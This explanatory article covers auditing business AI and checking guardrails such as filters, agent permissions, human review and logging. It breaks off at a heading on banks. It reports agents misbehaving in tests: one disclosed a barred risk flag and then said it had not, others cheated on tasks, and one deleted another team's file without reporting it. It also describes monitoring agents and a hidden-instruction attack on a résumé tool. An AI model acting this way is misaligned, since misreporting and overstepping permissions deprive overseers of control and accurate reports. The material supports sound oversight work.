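# Auditing AI used in business: what audits and ethical guardrails can and cannot establish

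## What is an AI audit, and what are its parts?

An AI audit is a systematic check of a stated claim about an artificial intelligence system against a stated standard, reported to someone who can act on the result. Firms use these systems to screen job applicants, price loans and insurance, answer customers and carry out office tasks, and they often cite an audit as evidence that the software behaves acceptably. The name comes from financial auditing. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that the method owes more to the audit studies social scientists began in the 1960s to find out whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. A company under financial audit has to open its books, but AI audits, Metaxa adds, are typically done from outside, without the firm's cooperation.

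Suppose an employer buys a tool to rank résumés for warehouse and shop jobs. The company that built the tool is the provider, and the employer, which uses it in its own business, is the deployer. The tool's intended purpose is the particular use, users and setting that the provider designed and tested it for. In this case, that is ranking applications for entry-level jobs in the United States, with a recruiter reading the ranking before rejecting anyone. The recruiter's reading is a guardrail, which is any rule, technical limit or human check meant to keep an AI system within acceptable behaviour. The contract comes with an audit report, which the provider's brochure summarises as "our tool is unbiased".

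An auditor compares a system with a criterion, which may be a law, a numerical threshold or the firm's own policy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system against criteria fixed in advance. Definitions differ more over independence. *AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) counts an evaluation as an audit only if it is independent of the system's development and serves accountability. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also includes the developer's internal audits. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, sees some value in an internal unit with enough power and independence of its own, but would call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*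 (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), developers did most evaluations of proprietary systems in-house at the time. The broader definition therefore covers much of the evidence a buyer meets that a narrower one would exclude, but it also means the buyer must always ask who did the checking.

An audit also needs someone who can act on its findings. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of the software that laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, stresses that an audit does not end with a thorough performance analysis. If the provider measures a gap between men and women and only files the result, it has run a test but not an audit, which would also require reporting the result to the employer, a regulator or a manager with the authority to withdraw the tool.

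### What an audit is not

Several related activities are often called AI audits, and *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) attributes many misplaced expectations to this loose use of the term.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which developers use mainly to compare models before release. A ranking model could do well on a public benchmark for matching people to jobs even if no one has checked how it treats a particular employer's applicants. Firms can also tune a product to a test they know in advance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a warning about this.

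In a red-team exercise, people attack the system to make it misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction in a résumé that tells the tool to rank that résumé first. A single successful attack proves that the failure can happen, but usually gives little idea of how often it does. Bogen adds that red teams can have different aims. Looking for unforeseen harms calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try, while testing a particular safeguard calls for specialists.

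An impact assessment is mostly paperwork, and firms do it mostly before they use a system. They describe whom the system could harm, how badly, and what they will do about it. Canada's federal institutions complete an assessment questionnaire before putting an automated decision system into production. Cen and Alur counted 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation in that questionnaire.

Continuous monitoring means following a system's outputs while it is in use and raising an alarm when a measure crosses a limit. It is not sharply distinct from auditing, since Vadlamani and colleagues want audits of deployed systems to become a kind of monitoring. Any of these activities can supply evidence to an audit. The audit adds the link between that evidence and a particular claim and criterion.

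### The five parts of a finding

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the facial recognition company IntelliVision advertised its software as having "zero gender or racial bias" without evidence to support the claim. The final order, issued in January 2025, settled the case and bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them.

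Testing alone would not rescue the brochure's sentence, because nobody could tell which test result would make it true or untrue. A complete finding has five parts: the system and its version, the property tested, the people or cases covered, the date, and the criterion. Suppose the auditor of the résumé tool had 4,000 real applications to work with, 1,800 from women and 2,200 from men, and that the tool shortlisted 396 of the women and 550 of the men. The selection rates are 22% and 25%. Dividing one group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often gives the impact ratio, here 0.22 / 0.25 = 0.88. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The auditor can then write:

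> In a July 2026 test, version 4.2 of the tool, at its default settings, shortlisted women at 0.88 times the rate of men. The test used 4,000 applications for entry-level warehouse and shop jobs in Ohio, received between January and June 2026. The ratio is above the threshold of 0.8 that the auditor set before the test.

This is a good deal less attractive in a brochure, but every part of it does some work.

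The version is included because a product can change almost completely while keeping its name. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved to a stronger underlying model and then added image capabilities. An audit standard suited to the original product would have been useless for the later one.

The property is what the auditor measured, in this case the difference in shortlisting rates between women and men. Accuracy is a separate property. A tool that shortlisted people by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 but would be of no use to the employer. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) that being more accurate than random selection may not be enough to show that a tool treats candidates' information fairly.

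An audit's result can depend heavily on which people or cases it covers. Metaxa's group asked chatbots thousands of questions about US abortion law and compared the answers with the law in each state. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it was as high as 99% in Vermont and as low as 44% in North Dakota, so the average was a poor guide for users in either state. An overall figure for a hiring tool could hide a similar spread between warehouses and offices, or between younger and older women.

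An audit finding should state both the day of the test and the period the cases came from, because an auditor can run a test today on applications submitted five years ago.

Bogen recommends that evaluators set the criterion, meaning the range of acceptable results, before they run the test. An auditor who waits for the result can choose a threshold that the tool passes. The choice of criterion can reverse a conclusion even when auditors act in good faith. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts, the news organisation ProPublica compared rates of false alarms between racial groups and found discrimination. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show how two analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has specified what fairness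 requires.

### Who audits, what they examine, and when

The provider's or deployer's own staff can audit a system, or the firm can hire an outsider, as in New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools. Journalists, academics, campaigners and sometimes competitors audit systems uninvited, and regulators audit them too. Cen and Alur call the hired outsider an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for people the firm has not hired, while other writers use "third-party" for auditors the firm pays. Because usage varies, a buyer who sees "third-party audit" in a brochure should check who paid for it.

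One of the earliest uninvited audits concerned SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines developed for travel agents in 1960. Rival airlines later noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. Only a regulator had the power to stop it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

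A regulator's audit can be very different. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools in the UK, with their consent. Its auditors worked mainly from policies, design documents, system specifications and interviews with staff. They made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

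An auditor may examine a model, an application or a firm's governance, a division that Diakopoulos takes from earlier work on auditing. In the résumé case, the model is the trained component that scores a résumé. The application is the whole product recruiters use, including its filters, settings and screens. Governance covers the procedures and responsibilities around both, such as who approves an update and who hears complaints. A clean result at one level does not show that the other levels are clean. For example, the ICO found recruitment tools with a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and a test of the scoring model alone would have missed it.

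Timing also affects what an auditor can learn. Before deployment there are no real decisions to study, so the auditor relies on test cases chosen to reflect the tool's intended purpose. A vague statement of purpose is therefore a problem for the audit as well as for the customer. After deployment the auditor can study how the tool treated real applicants, including in uses the provider never planned, but by then it may already have harmed someone. Rare or dangerous failures are thus a reason to test early, even though artificial cases represent real use less accurately.

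### Levels of access

With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. For the résumé tool, this means sending in résumés and recording the ranks. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal parameters or code. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, their term for information about how people built and deployed the system, including training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. This category also includes interviews with staff. Usage of these terms varies somewhat, and source code in particular is listed under both white-box and outside-the-box access.

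*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) uses an imaginary case to show what an auditor can learn with more than black-box access. A regional insurance agency advertises "the fairest rates possible", set by AI, and customers complain. The auditor submits a batch of test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. This finding requires only black-box access and supports a complaint. To learn why the quotes are higher, and so what the agency needs to repair, the auditor needs its data and development records. These show that the system relies on old figures from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more reported accidents.

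Access tends to depend on who the auditor is. The pairings below come from Vadlamani and colleagues, with the résumé tool as the example.

| Auditor | Usual access | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | White-box | Trace a gap between groups to the résumés used in training |
| A hired outsider | Grey-box | Check the provider's test methods and rerun some of the tests |
| A regulator | Grey-box or white-box | Review documents and logs against the law |
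| An uninvited outsider | Black-box | Submit résumés that differ only in the name, and compare the ranks |

How much access an auditor needs is disputed. But any audit report can state what access the auditor had, and Casper and colleagues say it should, because readers cannot interpret the result without that information.

### Why two firms are usually involved

Few employers have the data or engineers to train a ranking model, and a provider can spread the cost of one over many customers. So the firm that uses the tool to make decisions about people is often not the firm that knows how it works. A third firm may also be involved, since providers often build their products on other developers' models. An auditor who has the cooperation of just one firm may see only part of the system.

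The split between provider and buyer can also make it unclear who is responsible for compliance. The ICO found that some providers had tried to make the recruiters using their tools responsible for all data protection compliance, often under contracts so vague that they left recruiters uninformed. Providers may also fail to tell buyers about known problems. In another of Farley and Lansang's hypothetical cases, a news site buys a tool that adds interactive features to its articles, and the tool attaches a tasteless poll to a story about a woman's death. The provider knew that the tool favoured controversial polls and had banned certain words, but it never tested whether the ban worked or told the customer about the problem. Metaxa advises buyers to ask for an audit report before they sign, which is sound advice as long as they then check whose system, settings and applicants the report covers.

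### False, narrow and expired findings

If the auditor's finding about version 4.2 had counted 66 of the shortlisted women twice, the true number would be 330, the selection rate about 18%, and the impact ratio 0.73, which is below the threshold. The finding would have been false when the auditor signed it, and the remedy would be to withdraw it and count again.

If the count was right, the finding is true but narrow. It doesn't cover applicants over fifty, race, disability, or how the tool ranks accountants. The mistake is to call the tool "unbiased" based on one ratio for one kind of job, as the brochure does. The employer can remedy this by asking for tests of whatever the finding leaves out.

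Or suppose that in October the provider replaces the model inside the tool. The finding is still correct about version 4.2, but the employer no longer uses that version. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They are writing about the developers of the most advanced AI, but the same problem applies to a résumé tool that its provider can update overnight. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. One assumption for the résumé tool would be that the model has not changed since July.

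## What ethical guardrails do firms put on AI, and how can each be checked?

One guardrail is to have a recruiter read the résumé tool's ranking before rejecting anyone. The employer can also ban certain uses of the tool, require a manager's approval before a department starts using it, or restrict which records it can open. Some of these measures limit the AI system itself, while others govern the people who use or oversee it.

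For any guardrail, an auditor can ask whether it exists, whether it operated throughout the period, and whether it reduced harm. In the recruiter's case, the guardrail exists if the employer's procedure requires someone to read each résumé before a rejection. It operated from January to June if the records show a recruiter opening the résumé of every applicant rejected in those months. It reduced harm if fewer suitable applicants were rejected than would have been without it. If the recruiter opened every file but accepted every ranking, there would be good evidence that the guardrail existed and operated, even though it changed no outcomes.

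Documents and settings are often enough to show that a guardrail exists. To confirm that it kept operating, an auditor needs records from the whole period, because a guardrail that someone switched off for three weeks in March looks the same in July as one that ran without a break. To show that the guardrail has an effect, the firm needs a comparison, either with the same system without the guardrail or with cases whose right answers the auditor already knows. Certificates for a firm's governance procedures mostly cover whether guardrails exist and operate.

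### Written principles, banned uses and approval

A written policy sets out what the firm wants from AI and which uses it forbids. An auditor can check a specific rule, such as "No one may use the tool to estimate an applicant's age or health", by searching for cases where someone broke it, but a statement like "We use AI fairly" is too vague to check the system against.

A ban can prevent mistakes by staff who read it and want to follow it, but it doesn't change what the software can do. The ICO, for example, found recruitment tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. An employer that bought such a tool could forbid these searches, but removing the filter would be more reliable. To show that it applied the ban, the employer could give the auditor its search logs and its records of proposed uses that managers refused. A year with no recorded breaches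 is weak evidence if nobody looked for any. A fall in forbidden searches after the ban began might be evidence that it had an effect, provided the firm was already counting them.

Approval before deployment requires a named manager or committee to examine a system and agree to its use. This can stop a tool that has known defects or that nobody has tested on the job in question. It can't catch a fault that appears only in use, and the provider may update the product after approval.

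An auditor who checks approvals against the committee's own register will miss every system that nobody submitted. A better check starts from invoices and software accounts, lists the AI systems in use, and looks for an approval dated before each one's first day. If an employer has 40 systems and only 31 such approvals, nine went live without prior approval. The auditor also needs to examine the committee's decisions. A committee that approved all 60 proposals it received may have seen only good ones, or it may approve everything. If the minutes show that it sent back a hiring tool because nobody had tested it on older applicants, and that the later test found a gap which the provider then fixed, that is evidence that the review had an effect, at least in that case.

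### Instructions to the model

When a firm builds a chatbot on a language model, it usually gives the model written instructions that apply to every conversation, such as "do not promise refunds" or "never reveal internal notes to a customer". These instructions take little effort to write, and the firm can change them in minutes. They make forbidden replies less likely but cannot rule them out.

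How well these guardrails work depends heavily on the model. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as email and databases. The agents were given 12 routine tasks, including onboarding new staff, handling refunds and giving technical support, with nobody attacking them. Each institute built its own simulated workplace and ran every agent ten times on each task. Another model then graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria for doing the job correctly and for handling data safely, and people reviewed a tenth of the runs.

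On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs, while the other two did so in 31 and 33. Korea ran the same tasks separately and got similar results, with 59 of 60 for the best agent and about half for the others. But on the six tasks that Korea designed, even the best agent met every safety criterion in only 33 of 55 scored runs in Singapore and 27 of 51 in Korea, so its good record on the first set of tasks was a poor guide to its performance on the second.

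Agents could also complete a task correctly but unsafely. In one customer-support task, a simulated customer pressed for supplier details that the agent had no authority to disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the agents met every correctness criterion, but neither completed a fully safe run.

In one of the simulated refund cases, the agent correctly noted in its written reasoning that the customer's file carried an internal risk flag, that policy barred it from revealing the flag, and that a supervisor had to take over. It then disclosed the risk information to the customer and reported that it had not. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model GPT-5.6 Sol also raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. A model's statement that it understands a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will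 follow the rule.

An auditor can confirm that an instruction exists by reading the live configuration, and can check the change history to see whether it was there all along. To measure the instruction's effect, the auditor can run the same test cases with and without it, several times each because results vary between attempts. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks and found that 42.9% of single attempts passed, but all three attempts passed in only 26.5% of groups of three.

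The auditor also has to distinguish safe behaviour from failure to do the task. An agent that fails to send an email, for example, cannot leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked the safety criteria in such cases "not applicable". In Korea's runs, these made up 19.1% of one agent's safety criteria on the Korean tasks.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is separate software that checks a customer's request before it reaches the model, or the model's reply before it reaches the customer, and blocks whatever it classes as forbidden. It may be a list of words or another trained model. An output filter is a useful backup to the model's instructions because it can stop a reply that breaks them. It works best on content that looks different from ordinary replies, such as abuse or a card number. An invented refund term is harder to catch because it looks just like a real one.

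Suppose a bank's chatbot drafts 1,000,000 replies a month, and 1 in 1,000 contains something the bank forbids, such as personal investment advice. A filter catches 95% of the forbidden replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden replies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All replies | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

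If a filter checks a million replies a month, 1 in 1,000 of them forbidden, and it blocks 95% of forbidden replies and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, 50 forbidden replies get through each month. The filter also blocks 10,940 replies, of which 9,990, or about 9 in 10, are harmless. This happens because harmless replies outnumber forbidden ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless replies is far more than 95% of the forbidden ones. If 1 reply in 100 were forbidden, the same filter would let 500 through, and only about half of the blocked replies would be harmless. A provider's test figures are therefore of limited use to a deployer that doesn't know how common forbidden replies are in its own service.

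Whether this is a good filter depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the bank sends every blocked reply to staff, they will have to handle about 365 a day, most of them blocked by mistake. A looser setting would reduce that work but let more bad advice through.

The bank can easily check a sample of blocked replies, but the 50 forbidden replies that got through are mixed in with almost a million others. Someone who read 1,000 sent replies at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of them. Testers therefore run the filter on replies that people have already labelled, and a figure like 95% usually comes from such a test. It holds for the bank only if the labelled replies resemble the bank's own traffic. The overall rate can also hide poor performance on some kinds of reply. If 200 of the 1,000 forbidden replies were in Spanish and the filter caught 80% of those,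 it would miss 40 in Spanish and only 10 in all other languages, and the overall rate would still be 95%.

To check whether the filter is running, the auditor can compare the number of replies it examined with the number the chatbot produced, and ask what happens when the filter breaks down. Some systems might stop replying, while others might send every reply unchecked. To show the filter's effect, the bank should report both the drop from 1,000 forbidden replies to 50 and the 9,990 customers who were denied a harmless answer.

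### Permissions and spending limits for agents

An agent that can send email or issue refunds can do more damage than a chatbot that only writes text. The deployer can limit the agent's actions by giving it an account that can read customer records but not change them, a list of approved recipients, or a maximum refund. These limits hold whatever the model writes because other software enforces them. For example, the payment system can reject any refund above £50.

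Caps on refunds let a firm calculate the most it can lose through them. With a cap of £50 per refund and 40 refunds a day, one agent can lose the firm at most £2,000 a day. Three agents with separate caps of this size can lose £6,000, which is easy to overlook if each team sets its own. The caps don't prevent a wrong refund of £30, and an agent with permission to read a customer's file can read more of it than the task needs. Baek and colleagues count such excessive access as a separate type of failure.

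Recent tests give some idea of how often agents misbehave within the access they have. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model test results. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose or by crossing a boundary they should respect. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs.

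| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, each rate is a rough estimate. According to Faisal, the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table are a weak basis for choosing a model. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model clearly matters. But the rates describe models in Gray Swan's scenarios, not a deployer's own product with its own limits, and they don't carry over to other risks. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden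 instructions planted in material the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An instruction to be careful might have helped, but allowing the agent to delete only its own team's files would have prevented the loss.

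ShellBench results suggest a similar weakness in clerical work, although the tasks come from requests to personal assistants, not company workflows. Across 84,600 attempts by 19 models, 17.1% failed at least one safety criterion. Among attempts that got everything else right, 11.2% still did. In a task about freight invoices, 340 of 846 attempts failed a criterion on payments. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), which covers an earlier and smaller round of the test, lists failures that include recommending paying the same invoice twice or paying an inflated amount. A spending cap would catch only the large payments, but a payment system that rejects repeated invoice numbers would catch the duplicates.

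The ShellBench percentages may be too high. A language model graded most of the work, and human annotators who rechecked a sample of its safety verdicts confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. EconoTimes adds that when the model graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The criteria also don't measure severity, so a failure might be a duplicate payment or a detail missing from a plan.

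User reports are weaker evidence, but they come from real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 17.2% involve destructive actions and 6.6% unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the complaints, and one can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks went well. They do suggest that deployers should first check an agent's permission to delete things.

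Permissions are among the easier guardrails to check. The auditor can read the account settings and their change history, then ask the firm to attempt a forbidden refund from a test account and see whether the payment system refuses it. The auditor can also list the permissions the agent has never used, most of which the firm can easily remove. Refused requests in the logs are direct evidence that the limits work, as long as someone checks that the requests were harmful and not ordinary work.

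### Human review

Firms often respond to worries about automated decisions by involving a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against problems such as algorithmic bias (EDPS, 2025). The person may approve each recommendation, watch the system as it runs, or reconsider decisions afterwards. In principle, a reviewer can notice things the model has no information about, such as a good explanation for a career gap, but the evidence on whether reviewers correct biased advice is less encouraging.

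Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as job and loan applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict how well an applicant would do. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men.

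In the summer of 2023, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Some worked without a model, some saw the fair model's grades and some saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told participants which sort of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not help much. Professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those working without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic model favoured men and also discriminated against Italian applicants. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but this fairly weak influence was enough to reverse the gender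 bias. Participants also overrode the models partly to suit their own preferences, so their disagreement with the AI did not guarantee fairness.

The experiment was a simulation that rewarded participants for good predictions, and most would have earned more by always following either model. But real recruiters also work to an employer's targets, and in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, concludes in its summary of the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

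*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a real recruitment platform. It compares recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching by AI, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the lists from AI alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. This is consistent with the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, in which professionals also treated women better before a biased model advised them. People may judge reasonably well by themselves but be poor at correcting a recommendation they have already seen. If so, an employer might do better to have recruiters record their own view before they see the ranking, and could test this on a few hundred applications.

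A firm can easily document that human review exists and takes place, with a procedure, the reviewers' names, and a record of each decision and the time it took. Some firms might also cite how often reviewers disagree with the system, but that number can mislead. Suppose the résumé tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and recruiters overturn 100. That looks conscientious, but if only 40 of the overturned recommendations were wrong, the recruiters have fixed 40 errors and added 60, raising the total from 100 to 120.

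The employer can test the recruiters' review by mixing in cases with known answers, including some where the tool's recommendation is biased, and counting both the errors the recruiters correct and the good recommendations they wrongly change. It should also compare the impact ratio of the tool's recommendations with that of the final decisions. If the ratio is 0.88 both before and after review, the recruiters have not narrowed the gap.

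### Logging

A log records what the system received, what it produced, which version was running and what people did with the result. Without a log, a firm can hardly show that its other guardrails operated, though the log doesn't prevent anything by itself. For an agent, the log must include every email it sends and every record it opens. The agent's own summary can't replace the log, as the refund case above shows.

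An auditor should first check whether the log is complete. If the employer's HR system received 4,000 applications and the log has 3,940, the auditor needs to know whether the missing 60 are scattered or all come from the same week. Even careful researchers can have incomplete records. Koc and colleagues can reproduce the pass rates from archived records for 79 of their 94 combinations of model and software, but not for the other 15, because the exported data lacks the final list of accepted runs. The data also doesn't distinguish retries from first attempts.

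Few firms can read all their logs, so some use another model to search them. The UK's AI Security Institute used such a monitor to count how often agents in its cybersecurity tests left the permitted scope or took a prohibited action. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, the institute tested it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A business could use the same method. If its monitor finds 80% of known breaches and reports 12 in a month, the true number is probably nearer 15, assuming the 12 are genuine and the known breaches are typical.

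Logging reduces harm only if someone acts on the records. A firm could show that its logs help by comparing how long faults went undiscovered before and after it began logging. Logs also create a privacy risk because they hold applicants' and customers' personal details, so the auditor should check who can open them and when the firm deletes them.

### Complaints and appeals

An appeal route lets people affected by a decision ask for a review by someone with the power to change it. An appeal can correct a mistake after it happens and alert the firm to a fault its tests missed. But people can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal, and EDPS points out that they are not always aware that an automated system is making decisions about them.

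For this reason, a low number of complaints proves little. In the résumé tool's July test, 3,054 of the 4,000 applicants did not make the shortlist. If 12 of them appealed and six succeeded, that would not show how many of the other 3,042 rejections were wrong. An auditor can learn more by submitting test complaints to see whether they reach a person, how long an answer takes, and whether that person can reverse a decision. The auditor should also pick some successful appeals and ask what the firm changed in the system afterwards.

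More than one guardrail failed in the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and flew, and the airline then rejected his claim.

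Air Canada pointed out to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that the chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy. The link was a guardrail of sorts, and it was there in the conversation when Moffatt needed it, but it did not prevent the loss. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

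Complaining to Air Canada had also failed. Moffatt had sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation, and a representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and promised to update it, but the airline still refused the refund.

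## What does a review of a firm's procedures show about its AI?

After Jake Moffatt complained, Air Canada promised to update its chatbot. An auditor reviewing the airline's procedures would want to know who was responsible for the update and whether they made it. The auditor would rely on documents, records and interviews, and might never test the chatbot itself.

Suppose the employer that bought the résumé tool requires an analyst to test each new version on past applications and the head of recruitment to sign off the result before recruiters use it. The provider's release notes list 14 updates in the past year. The employer has test records for 12 of them and signatures for 11 of those 12, but two of the signatures came after the new version went live. It therefore followed its own rule for nine of the 14 updates.

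The auditor would then interview the analyst and the head of recruitment separately. If the analyst describes a shorter test than the written one, or the head of recruitment can't name a result that would have led to a refusal, the procedure is weaker than the nine complete records suggest. The auditor also reads the test records and may spot a bad result or a poorly designed test, but usually doesn't rerun the tests. Even 14 complete records out of 14 would be evidence about the employer's conduct, and would not establish whether any version of the tool treated women or older applicants unfairly.

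### Which schemes involve testing the model?

A firm that wants to show it has good procedures can point to a certificate, a published framework or a legal declaration. The main ones differ in who does the checking and who, if anyone, tests a model.

| Scheme | Who checks | What a good result means | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification company | The firm's procedures meet the standard | The firm, where its own procedures call for it |
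| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless the firm hires someone | The firm reports that it follows the advice | The firm |
| AIUC-1 | The company behind the standard, and an audit firm | A particular AI agent passed tests, and the controls around it met the standard | The company behind the standard |
| SR 26-2, US guidance for banks | The bank's own validators | The bank considers a model fit for its use | The bank |
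| EU AI Act | Usually the provider | The provider declares that its system meets the law | The provider |

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers a firm's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which the firm governs the AI it builds or uses. To meet the standard, a firm has to assess the risks of its AI and its effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. It also has to compare its controls with the 38 listed in an annex and justify any it leaves out. A certification company first reads the firm's documents, then uses records and interviews to check that staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

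The review results in a management-system certificate, which is a finding that the firm's procedures for governing AI meet a standard, not a finding about how a model behaves. The firm chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own limits for acceptable risk. Suppose two providers both test their hiring tools for gaps between men and women. One investigates any impact ratio below 0.8, and the other any ratio below 0.6. If each follows its rule and documents the results, both could earn the certificate, although a ratio of 0.7 would prompt an investigation only at the first. A buyer should therefore ask what the certificate covers and also ask for the test results.

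Until July 2025, certifiers had no rules written specifically for auditing AI management. ISO (2025) says the new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. Much of what it adds concerns auditors' competence, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, links to the newness of the market. IEC (2025) classes certification as a third-party assessment, although the firm being assessed is the certifier's customer. The new rules should make auditors more likely to understand the test records a firm shows them, but the audit still doesn't test the model itself. Certificates issued in 2024 predate these rules.

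The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice. Its four parts are "govern" (responsibilities and policy), "map" (describing a system's use and whom it could affect), "measure" (testing and tracking the system) and "manage" (deciding what to do with the results). A firm that takes "measure" seriously will test its models, but NIST sets no pass mark and certifies nobody, so a brochure that calls a product "NIST-aligned" is making only the firm's own claim.

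AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), does include tests by someone other than the provider. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the customer fix gaps in its policies and technical controls. It then tests the agent with simulated attacks, looking for failures such as leaked data, unsafe use of tools, and obedience to instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. An audit of the evidence follows. BSI offers the part of the certification that covers policies, processes and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing by a firm that sells help with certification, describes 51 requirements, with technical tests at least every quarter and a yearly review of controls.

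Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate thus shows something about how an agent behaved, but how much depends on the scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses the auditor from firms that AIUC accredits. AIUC also writes the standard, helps its customers prepare and runs the tests. A customer of the vendor could reasonably ask to see the failed tests as well as the certificate.

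### How banks check their models

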